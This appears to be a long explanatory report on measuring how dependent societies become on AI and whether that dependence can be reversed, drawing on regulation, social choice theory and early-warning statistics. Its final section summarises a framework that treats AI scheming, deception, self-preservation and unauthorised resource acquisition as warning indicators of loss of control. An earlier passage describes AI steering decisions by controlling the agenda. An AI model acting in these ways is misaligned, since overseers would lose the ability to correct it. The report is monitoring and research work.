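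British rules require banks and insurers to set the longest disruption that each important service could tolerate, and to show that they could stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. Under a separate regime, the Treasury can designate suppliers as critical third parties if their failure could threaten the whole financial system. Designated suppliers must test how well they cope with disruption and prepare for an orderly end to their services.

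The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published a report in October 2025 on how authorities could monitor AI in finance. The report focuses particularly on reliance on a few suppliers and how easily firms could replace them. The Board found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring and lacked comparable data. Chong notes that the Board cited the study of ChatGPT outages as an example of how researchers can measure AI's effect on markets.

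A bank could satisfy all of these rules even if none of its employees could do the work without AI. Suppose it uses one company's AI to decide which payments look like fraud. Its exit plan might be to switch to a second company's AI within a week, or to run an openly available model on its own computers. Either plan would be sensible if the first company went bankrupt, but wouldn't help if investigators found that all such models were missing the same new kind of fraud and the bank had to check payments by hand.

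The British limit on disruption comes closest to addressing that case, because it applies whatever the cause. To use it, regulators could add to firms' existing tests a scenario in which no general-purpose AI is available from any supplier for ten working days. The bank would then have to report its cover for urgent payments, as the hospital does for urgent scans.

Exit plans also tend to assume that only one firm is leaving. According to a figure in LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together account for nearly 80% of language model use. If the three had equal shares and one failed, the remaining services would together have to take on over a third more work at once. GitHub's seven-hour outage began when traffic reached a new peak, so a rush of customers from one failed supplier could bring down another. Supplier tests should therefore include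 a case where the second supplier is overloaded.

### Who could still decide to stop

A hospital might pass every test of whether it could maintain its output without AI and still be unable to stop using it, because nobody has the power to make that decision. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen to whole societies without any AI system seizing control.

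People influence the economy, culture and government partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need them. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, whoever wins the election. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would weaken. The changes could also reinforce one another, because companies that gained economic power could use it to shape culture and politics. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

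Competition would limit people's choices even if they still owned the companies, held the votes and gave the AI its instructions. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, people could use them to understand policy and defend their interests better than before. But a company that insists on slow human decisions may still lose its customers to one that does not, even if the owners of both would prefer to keep people in charge. The strength of this pressure depends on the industry and the law. For example, aviation regulators still require two pilots on large airliners, so no airline can gain an advantage by dropping one.

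Other critics question the assumption that institutions serve people fairly well today. Public understanding and political influence may have been declining for decades before AI, in which case people may be less able to resist than the argument implies. Anyone measuring the change would also need a baseline from before AI, because a committee that rubber-stamps an AI's advice may previously have rubber-stamped a consultant's.

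The argument describes a possible path but does not show how far any society has gone along it. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make that progress measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if the group always chooses what the coalition's members agree on, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

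Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. In a hospital committee of five that chooses new scanners by majority vote, any three members form a decisive coalition, so there are ten minimal ones. Suppose two members retire and the hospital gives their votes to AI systems. Later it requires both systems to agree to any purchase, and finally it lets one system decide alone.

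| | Five people | Three people, two AI systems | Both AI systems must agree | One AI system decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal decisive coalitions | 10 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Members in each | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Average share who are people | 100% | 60% | 33% | 0% |
| Coalitions made up only of people | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row changes most at the first step. People still have three votes out of five, but they can overrule the AI systems only if all three agree. Under the later rule, each purchase still needs a person's vote, so the hospital could truthfully say a human approves every decision, even though the people can no longer buy anything that either AI system opposes.

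In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This alone does not mean that AI is in control, because a committee of five people who must all agree also has only one minimal coalition, which contains all five. Auditors therefore need to consider both the number of minimal coalitions and the share of members who are people. Even the arrangement in the table's last column is reversible if the hospital's director can rewrite the committee's rules, so auditors should ask the same questions about whoever has that power.

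AI can also gain influence without a vote. If software narrows 12 scanners to two before a hospital committee meets, the committee's five members hold all the votes but can choose only between those two. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, calls this agenda control and describes it as the subtlest of three ways people could lose power. The other two are removing people from decisions and giving AI a vote. The hospital could check for agenda control by adding two of the rejected scanners, chosen at random and unmarked, to the final list. If the committee often picked one of them, the software would be changing the outcome.

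In the interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A low override rate could mean that the AI is usually right or that people have stopped checking its recommendations. To find out which, an institution could add a few recommendations it knows are wrong and see whether people override them, with a safeguard to stop anyone from acting on them.

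Moon and Boudreaux also advise organisations to benchmark reversibility, which means assessing whether they could return decisions to humans if needed. They say this requires keeping expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for deliberation. The hospital could add this to its ten-day test by having the committee make one real decision without AI, then asking what would happen if the director wanted to keep the AI off on day 11. An insurer might stop paying, the board might have to approve the change, or a contract might forbid it. The hospital can then identify who controls each obstacle and ask how long they would take to remove it.

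### What going back would cost

Some of those obstacles are financial. Suppose that the nine extra doctors the department would need in year five to read all its scans without AI would cost $3.6 million a year, and that the AI costs $2 million a year. If the hospital can cancel the AI at any time, going back costs it an extra $1.6 million a year. If its contract has seven years left and can't be cancelled, it has to pay for the AI as well as the doctors, so going back costs an extra $3.6 million a year, more than twice as much, even though nobody's skill has changed.

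AI companies and their suppliers also sign long agreements for data centres, chips and electricity, which can create lock-in on a much larger scale. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Announced totals are a poor measure of lock-in because they can mix binding contracts with plans companies could still drop. A better measure is how much the buyers would owe, and to whom, if they stopped today.

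Data centres that have lost money can also make AI harder to give up. Once a company has built a data centre, it does better selling computing at any price above its running costs than leaving the machines idle. A slump in demand could therefore make AI cheaper, and in the models of AI adoption, a period of low prices can leave a population relying on AI after prices rise again.

Even if every hospital and bank had passed its withdrawal test, many people might oppose a retreat from AI because they had come to depend on money from the industry. A town may get most of its taxes from a data centre, a pension fund may hold shares in AI companies, and a government may have planned its budget around their growth. Investors' losses are a smaller obstacle and would not make dependence irreversible on their own. They lost heavily on telecommunications networks after 2000, and the economy recovered.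 AI chips also wear out or become outdated within several years, so much of the investment loses its value unless companies keep renewing it.

A government could track the economic cost of giving up AI with three figures: the payments due on AI contracts more than three years from now, the share of public revenue that comes from AI companies, and the number of jobs that would be lost if AI spending halved. It would also need to know how much of the contract payments the government itself must make, since it can lower its own cost of stopping by negotiating a right to cancel in advance.

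## Checking the data for slower recovery

Withdrawal tests cost money and disrupt work, so few institutions will run them often. Ecologists and climate scientists use a cheaper method. They look for *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears some kinds of tipping threshold. If the method worked for AI dependence, a government could look for an approaching threshold in ordinary records it already collects, without asking anyone to stop using AI.

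### Why recovery slows

Suppose that 20% of a town's office workers use AI in a normal month, and that a free trial raises the share to 30%. Once the trial ends, the share drifts back towards 20%. Call the distance from normal *y*, so that *y* starts at 10 points. In the simplest case, *y* shrinks at a speed proportional to its size:

dy/dt = −ky, so y(t) = y(0) × e^(−kt)

The *return rate*, *k*, sets how fast the town recovers. If *k* is 0.5 a month, the disturbance shrinks by half in 1.4 months (ln 2 / 0.5). If *k* is 0.1 a month, shrinking by half takes 6.9 months.

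A ball in a valley illustrates why *k* falls near a threshold. The bottom of the valley is the lasting state, and if the ball is pushed over the nearest ridge, it rolls into another valley. As conditions approach the threshold, the bottom and the ridge move closer together and the slope between them flattens, so the ball rolls back more slowly after a small push. At the threshold, the bottom and the ridge meet, the valley disappears and *k* reaches zero. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple example in which *k* is proportional to the distance between the bottom and the ridge.

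The models of AI adoption have a type of threshold near which the recovery rate, *k*, is proportional to the square root of the change in conditions still needed to reach it. When a quarter of that change remains, the system still recovers half as fast as it did at the start, so half of the slowing happens in the last quarter of the change.

Real records seldom contain one clean disturbance. Small shocks arrive all the time, such as a new feature, an outage or a busy month, and slower recovery then shows up in two other ways. Each reading keeps a fraction e^(−kt) of the distance from normal at a time *t* earlier, and new shocks add something unrelated. The correlation between readings a time *t* apart is therefore

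correlation = e^(−kt)

The variance, *V*, is the average squared distance from normal. Over a short time *dt*, recovery reduces it by about 2kV × dt, while new shocks add D × dt, where *D* measures their strength. The two balance when

V = D/(2k)

The table shows what happens if *k* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 a month while *D* stays at 1.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to undo half a disturbance | 1.4 months | 6.9 months |
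| Correlation between one month and the next | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Variance | 1 | 5 |

Only the variance depends on *D*, the strength of the shocks. If AI companies begin to release larger updates, the larger shocks raise the variance but leave the correlation unchanged. If outages become rarer, the shocks weaken, which can cancel out the effect of slower recovery on the variance. Analysts therefore look for a rise in both the variance and the correlation.

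### Turning a record into a warning

*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An analyst removes the trend from the record, divides it into overlapping windows, and computes the variance and correlation in each. The analyst then measures whether both rise over time and compares the rise with what chance would produce, though every step of the procedure can create a false signal.

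Suppose AI use grows by exactly one percentage point a month. In a 24-month window, this growth produces a variance of about 48 (24²/12). If growth speeds up to two points a month, the variance quadruples. An analyst who forgot to remove the trend would mistake this increase for a strong warning, even though the data contain no fluctuations. Subtracting a straight line is not enough, because growth that speeds up follows a curve. A smoothing filter can follow the curve, but if it follows the data too closely, it also removes the slow fluctuations that would reveal slower recovery.

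Survey results become noisier as AI spreads. If 5% of people use AI, the variance from random sampling is proportional to 0.05 × 0.95. At 30%, it is proportional to 0.30 × 0.70, which is more than four times as much. The variance can therefore rise even in a country that is far from a threshold. Sampling errors are independent from one survey to the next, so they do not raise the correlation between successive surveys.

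The window should contain at least 30 to 50 readings, and analysts often start with one half as long as the record. Five years of monthly figures provide 60 readings, so a window of that length would contain 30, the minimum. Shorter windows give erratic estimates, while longer ones mix recent slowing with years of normal behaviour.

Most analysts measure the rise with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of windows. Ten windows make 45 pairs. If the later window has the higher value in 36 of them and the lower value in nine, τ is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6. Neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so their values tend to drift up or down together, which can produce a high τ by chance. To check how often this happens, the analyst can generate 1,000 artificial records with the same overall variance and correlation but no change in the return rate, and put them through the same steps. If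 200 of them reach a τ of 0.6, the rise in the real data is weak evidence of slower recovery.

Trying several settings also makes a false positive more likely. Someone who tries 20 combinations of filter and window on a record with no signal should expect about one to pass a 5% significance test. Analysts should therefore choose the settings in advance or publish the results for every combination.

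### Yeast, a lake and ten beehives

The clearest evidence for critical slowing down comes from yeast. For *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) grew populations in a sugar that the cells break down together, so a population that becomes too sparse dies out. Each day the researchers moved a small part of every population to fresh sugar and threw the rest away. Moving one part in 750 is a dilution factor of 750, and a higher factor acts like a higher death rate. Between factors of about 500 and 1,600, a population survived or died out depending on its starting size. Above that range, every population died out.

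The researchers tracked at least 46 populations at each dilution factor for five days. Closer to the threshold, fluctuations in population size grew more than fourfold relative to the average size. The time over which these fluctuations stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week. Populations far from the threshold also recovered from a one-day dose of salt that wiped out those nearer to it.

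Even here, the warning came fairly late. The fluctuations began to grow substantially at a factor of about 1,000, and the correlation time rose markedly only above 1,200. A later yeast experiment, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, put the threshold at about 1,505. The researchers also had many copies of the same system, and 46 populations gave them as many readings in five days as a single population would have given in 230.

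In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the method on a whole lake. They added 42 largemouth bass over two summers to a lake full of smaller fish, and left a nearby lake alone for comparison. They measured chlorophyll, which indicates how much algae is in the water, as often as every five minutes. The chlorophyll's variance rose and its return rate fell close to zero more than a year before the food web finished changing.

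The change was already under way when the signals appeared, which makes that result less impressive than it sounds. The experiment also didn't test whether removing the bass at that point would have stopped the change. Carpenter and colleagues say they had created ideal conditions, with slow change, frequent measurements and a second lake exposed to the same weather. Ordinary monitoring is harder. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) studied existing lake records in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

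The method failed in a November 2026 test on honeybees, even though the test had frequent data and a comparison group. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) compared five hives that collapsed after a mite infestation with five that survived. They scored each signal by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

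| Signal | Daily temperature | Temperature every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and correlation often rose in the hives that later failed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives. Average temperature distinguished the two groups slightly better than either measure. Ten hives are too few to measure this precisely, but simulations gave similar results. The signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, and one year of data gave no reliable warning.

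The number of false alarms also depends on how sensitive the alarm is. In the experiment reported in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a sensitive setting gave up to 16 days' warning, but more than half of its alarms were false. A stricter setting cut the false-positive rate to about 10% but caught at most 65% of the real cases.

Simpler signs may also appear sooner. In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, behaviour first changed about two generations before the collapse, and fluctuations grew about one generation before it. With AI, a change in what trainees practise might similarly show up well before any statistical pattern in the number of experts.

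Evidence from human systems is mixed. Dai and colleagues cite research that found rising variance or correlation before the cascading power failure in western North America in 1996. According to Scheffer and colleagues, prices in financial markets become more volatile before some crashes and unusually calm before others. Traders also profit from any pattern they discover, and their trading soon removes it. Neither case resembles a society losing a skill over many years.

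### The dispute over the Atlantic

The most contested warning concerns the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water north. Scientists have monitored it continuously only since 2004. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) therefore used sea temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in for the AMOC's strength. Their variance and correlation left the normal range around 1970 and continued to rise. The April 2023 preprint estimated that the AMOC would reach its threshold around 2057 (95% confidence interval 2034 to 2128).

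The date depends on assumptions that the temperature record can't confirm. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed a particular type of threshold and a steady approach to it. To remove global warming from the record, they subtracted twice the world's average temperature rise, whereas an earlier study subtracted it once. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (*New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, 2023) simulated a collapse in a detailed climate model and found that the usual signals depended on which years before the collapse they analysed. They proposed instead measuring the fresh water that the AMOC carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. That measure also suggested that the AMOC is heading for a threshold.

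Researchers still disagree about how much anyone can know about a future collapse. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) also finds signs that the AMOC is approaching a tipping point, but notes that the likelihood of a collapse before 2100 remains in dispute. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) raises the question of whether anyone can yet anticipate such changes, because a simulated collapse may be a temporary response rather than a move between two lasting states.

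Even if all of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's assumptions hold, the signal is useful only for a limited time. In their example, the AMOC takes 110 years to reach its threshold. With 50-year windows, an analyst could detect the rise in variance only from about 47 years before the threshold. In the last 16 years or so, a chance fluctuation would probably tip the system before the analyst could collect another window of data.

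The researchers in this dispute have 150 years of monthly readings and well-tested physics. Records of chatbot use go back about four years, and nobody has established which of those records could serve as a proxy for a society's dependence on AI.

### Transitions without a warning

Critical slowing down appears only if conditions move gradually towards a threshold. A large shock can push a system directly into a different stable state. In Lambiotte's simulations, for example, a temporary jump in the benefit of AI could leave the population permanently reliant on it, with no warning in the records from before the jump. A run of small shocks in the same direction can have the same effect, and *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) argues that such chance transitions give no true warning.

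In a rate-driven transition, conditions change faster than the system can adjust, although it could have coped with the same change if it had happened more slowly. Suppose a profession needs five years to redesign its training. If AI takes over beginners' tasks gradually over 15 years, the profession can keep finding other work for trainees to learn from. If this happens in two years, several years of trainees miss the practice, and there may be too few teachers when the new courses are ready. The return rate never approaches zero, so an analyst would have no slowdown in recovery to detect.

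Fast change also makes ordinary thresholds harder to see. The simulations in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* show that how fast conditions worsen can strongly affect whether the signals are detectable.

An analyst may also be measuring the wrong variable. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) presents fairly simple ecological models that collapse without the usual warning signals. Recovery slows only for a particular combination of changes, and the recorded variable may contribute little to it. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports a similar result and warns that a system may be close to a threshold even without a clear signal.

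### Warnings without a transition

Recovery can take longer for ordinary reasons. The imaginary hospital took twice as long to recover from its year-five test as from its year-one test, but only because the backlog was twice as large. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the warning signals but never go through a transition.

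Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models with the opposite pattern, in which the valley becomes narrower and steeper near the threshold, so recovery speeds up and both signals fall.

The way researchers choose their cases can make the method look better than it is. Scheffer and colleagues report that correlation rose before all eight abrupt climate changes in one study, but that study chose its cases because an abrupt change had followed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) demonstrated the problem by simulating populations under constant conditions, with no approaching threshold, and picking out 266 that had died out by chance. Many of these showed rising variance and correlation just before dying out.

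Those populations died out because several unlucky steps in a row carried them far from normal. A run of steps in the same direction raises the correlation, and the unusual distance from normal raises the variance. Anyone who studied only the 266 would conclude that the signals had given a good warning. Experiments like the one with yeast avoid this mistake because researchers follow every population, including those that survive.

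Machine-learning detectors have these problems too. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated records with and without an approaching threshold. It did better than any single traditional signal on complex simulated data and on some real data. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) notes that such detectors succeed on artificial data but have rarely been tested on real records. A detector for dependence on AI would have to be trained on models like that of Frigerio and colleagues, so its results would depend on those models' assumptions.

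### What slowing would look like in a model of AI use

In Frigerio and colleagues' main example, the population tips into heavy AI use when the benefit of AI passes about 0.925. They did not publish return rates, so the figures below are a new calculation from their two equations.

The calculation starts from the lasting state in which few people use AI. Let *u* be a small disturbance to adoption and *v* a small disturbance to average skill. Close to the lasting state, the two equations reduce to

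du/dt = −Au − Bv

dv/dt = −0.05u − 0.05v

*A* is how strongly adoption returns to normal, and *B* is how strongly a loss of skill pushes adoption up. A disturbance fades at a combination of two rates, which are the solutions for *k* of

k² − (A + 0.05)k + 0.05(A − B) = 0

The slower rate reaches zero at the threshold, where *A* equals *B*. The last column is in weeks, converted from the model's time units using Krakauer's 48-day half-life for unused skills.

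| Benefit of AI | A | B | Faster rate | Slower rate | Time to undo half a disturbance at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.3975 | 0.0050 | 0.398 | 0.049 | 7 weeks |
| 0.80 | 0.1949 | 0.0102 | 0.198 | 0.047 | 7 weeks |
| 0.90 | 0.0881 | 0.0232 | 0.108 | 0.030 | 11 weeks |
| 0.92 | 0.0615 | 0.0353 | 0.098 | 0.013 | 26 weeks |

The slower rate barely changes until the benefit is well above 0.80. If the benefit rose steadily from 0.60 to the threshold over two years, it would spend only the last eight weeks above 0.90. If a disturbance struck when the benefit reached 0.90, the population would cross the threshold before it had recovered halfway.

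The faster rate, which governs how quickly adoption first responds to a disturbance, gives an earlier signal, halving between 0.60 and 0.80. But it falls mainly because AI is catching up with the pay from working alone, which happens whether or not there is a threshold ahead.

Recovery can also slow in a population that has no tipping threshold. If AI users in a second population keep 80% of full skill, the model has no threshold at any benefit. When the benefit is 0.90, the faster rate is 0.109, almost the same as in the first population. When the benefit reaches 1, the slower rate has fallen to 0.010, lower than any in the table. Yet adoption rises without a jump, from 2% at a benefit of 0.90 to 18% at 1 and 82% at 1.05, and it comes back down the same way if the benefit falls. An analyst watching for slower recovery could therefore judge this population to be at greater risk than the one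 that is about to tip.

The slowing would also be hard to detect in time. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give formulas for how long a record must be to distinguish a change in the return rate from chance. Even the large drop in the first example, from 0.5 to 0.1 a month, would take roughly eight to 12 years to confirm. For the AI model, if we treat the slower rate as if it acted alone, an analyst would need about 24 to 34 years of data with the benefit held at 0.90, or five to 13 years with it held at 0.92.

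A warning that came just after the threshold was crossed might still be useful, because adoption can lag behind the benefit by months, as it did in Lambiotte's simulations. During that time, a higher price for AI could still prevent the jump. But the formulas require years of data.

### Which records could be used

No existing record is frequent, long and closely related to unaided skill all at once.

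| Record | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coding activity on GitHub | Daily figures over many years | It mostly measures work done with AI available |
| US payroll figures by age | 66 monthly readings from January 2021 to June 2026 | Hiring also follows the economy, and the number of experts changes over decades |
| Surveys of AI use | They measure adoption directly | Most take place a few times a year, and questions change |
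| Cancer checks on days without AI | They measure unaided skill | With about 200 patients a month, luck alone moves a detection rate by about three points |
| Tests of unaided skill | They measure the right thing | Yearly tests would take 30 years to fill one window |

AI is probably changing too fast for the method to work on a whole country. The method requires conditions to stay nearly constant within each window, but near-daily AI use among US adults more than doubled in five months of 2026. A window of 30 monthly readings would span several generations of AI models and very different habits.

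Records from many towns could shorten the wait, as parallel records did with yeast. If 100 towns behaved independently and were equally close to a threshold, their combined records could in principle show slower recovery within months instead of decades. But real towns use the same few AI services and face the same price changes, so 100 of them would provide much less information than 100 separate flasks of yeast.

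### Creating a small disturbance on purpose

Scheffer and colleagues point out that the most direct measure is to disturb a system slightly and time its recovery. That is rarely practical for an ocean current, but an employer could test its dependence on AI this way.

Suppose a government department has 40 similar offices in which about a fifth of the staff use AI. It gives 20 of them, chosen at random, a month of free access and training, then returns them to normal terms. At the end of the month, AI use in these offices is 16 percentage points higher than in the other 20. If the gap takes four weeks to halve to eight points, the return rate is ln 2 / 4, or 0.17 a week. If the gap takes ten weeks to halve when the test is repeated a year later, the rate has dropped to 0.07 a week. Comparing the two groups accounts for general growth in AI use, so the department doesn't have to estimate that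 trend and remove it.

A slower return would not prove that a threshold was near, because the harmless population in the model also recovers slowly. The department could distinguish a harmless slowdown from a sign of a nearby threshold by testing how much unaided skill its long-term AI users have kept. If they have kept most of it, the slowdown is probably harmless. If they have lost most of it, the department has reason to protect unaided practice while most of its staff still work without AI.

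In an organisation that already relies on AI, the same measurement has the opposite meaning. Heavy use is now the normal state, and the disturbance is an outage that briefly forces people to work without AI. If they start using it again within hours of the outage ending, heavy use is firmly established. If they return more slowly after each outage, the organisation may be nearing the point where it would go back to working without AI. A manager who measures resilience by how quickly everyone is using AI again would mistake this slowdown for a loss of resilience.

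## Combining the indicators into forecasts

An *indicator* is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly because a change in it alters their estimate of how likely irreversible dependence on AI is. A health service that tests its doctors, counts its trainees and times its recovery from outages will get conflicting results. It needs a way to combine them into one estimate, and a rule for how high that estimate must be before it acts.

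### Why adoption is a poor indicator

Adoption is the easiest figure to get, but it doesn't show whether people are *disempowered*, meaning that they have lost influence over what happens. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many would be glad of the help. Disempowerment overlaps with dependence, but a treasurer who can't do the accounts without AI and still decides where the money goes is dependent without being disempowered. Research on military AI has the same measurement problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats a call by Kulveit and colleagues for ways to tell AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

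The post suggests adding several kinds of evidence to adoption figures, starting with interviews. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use its Claude models. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. A count of users would not show either change, and a company that has reorganised its jobs has more to undo if it wants to stop using AI. The sample leaves out companies that tried AI and gave it up.

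Another option is a formal measure of power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from the idea that people have power if they can attain a wide variety of goals. Suppose a clerk could once do six of ten useful tasks alone, and after some years with AI can do nine with it and three without. The clerk's power has risen when the AI is available and fallen when it isn't, so researchers would need to report both figures. The post adds that options are worth little to people who don't understand them, such as someone with a remote control for the universe who doesn't know what the buttons do.

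Researchers can also test whether people can predict what a system will do. The post contrasts an artist who can produce a particular picture with someone who prompts an AI and picks from the results. A hospital could have its staff predict the AI's answer on each of 50 cases before seeing it. Falling accuracy would suggest that the staff understand the system less well, though accuracy would also fall temporarily after an update.

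Finally, the post suggests planting errors for overseers to catch, as in the test of AI recommendations described earlier. A reply to the post warns that such tests mainly detect failures that testers expect. Staff may also notice an error but keep quiet because they fear liability, or their managers may respond too slowly. An institution should therefore record both whether anyone spots a planted error and how long it takes to correct it.

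### What Anthropic's data measure

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these results.

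The study covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential of the rest to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. According to Anthropic's summary, the potential was severe for beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300, for value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for actions in 1 in 6,000. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test with only four levels, because a model that always confused mild with moderate would pass it.

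The trend comes from a different sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. People may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or better models may have given users fewer technical failures to report, which would raise the share of other conversations in the sample. Users also rated the conversations with disempowerment potential more favorably than average, so a fall in disempowerment would not necessarily raise ratings.

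The study provides little information about dependence, partly by design. Sharma and colleagues do not treat the loss of a skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Their example is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. They also filter out much of the technical work in which programmers might be losing skills.

They rated reliance separately and found severe reliance in about 1 conversation in 2,500. The share of users who are dependent could be much lower or higher. If dependent users have ten times as many conversations as others and reveal their dependence in every one, they make up about 1 user in 25,000. If they have the same number of conversations as others but reveal their dependence in only 1 out of 100, they make up 1 user in 25. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to find out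 which estimate is closer.

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people use Claude for. Its *automation share* is the share of conversations in which someone delegates a task with little further input. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. In the survey, 68% said they learned more with AI, and people who delegated more were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and "do not rule out skill erosion". It could check for erosion by inviting a random sample of respondents to take a short test without AI each year, since it can already link their answers to how they use Claude.

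Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This reading load could be an early indicator, because people who cannot read all the output have to trust it or check only a sample.

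### What official surveys and indices measure

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. The figure jumped to about 18%, which could be mistaken for a near doubling of adoption within weeks.

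The survey has also given false reassurance. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart from September 2025 that seemed to show large companies using AI less. Under the broader question, the share of large companies using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. On 19 October the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, which may cause another break in the series.

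The result also depends on whom researchers ask and how they count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. Nine in ten of those executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

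Adoption figures can still help a government decide where to test first. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* uses the Census data to show that the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026. The share of all businesses using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% over the same period.

The Census Bureau's AI supplement comes closer to measuring dependence. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) reports that the supplement covers 15 business functions and asks whether firms have changed their training or workflows because of AI. The Bureau could also ask, "If you lost all AI tools for two weeks, how much of your normal work could your staff do?" Managers would often guess wrong, but changes in their answers would show where to run withdrawal tests.

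*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader measure, which would track the power that technology companies, governments, academia and civil society have over one another. For each pair, it would record the resources one side has, how it uses them, which of the other side's actions it can affect and by how much, and what each side loses as a result. A panel of experts would choose the indicators over several rounds of anonymous questions and feedback. The index has no data yet. Because it measures power between groups of people, it could also miss a case in which all four become dependent on AI together. Its most useful part for measuring dependence is what one side would lose by refusing, such as what a hospital would lose by leaving its AI supplier.

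### Borrowing from military intelligence

Intelligence agencies have long had to judge from scattered signs whether something rare and serious is coming. During the Cold War, US analysts developed a method called *indications and warning* to anticipate events such as missile launches and troop build-ups. They listed what an enemy would probably do before an attack, then watched for evidence of it.

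*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts the method to AI that escapes human control. It defines an indicator as something to watch for and an *indication* as evidence that it is happening. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour. Warning levels run from 0 to 5. Level 0 means there is no sign of these, level 1 means signs have been seen only in research, and level 5 means people can no longer correct the system.

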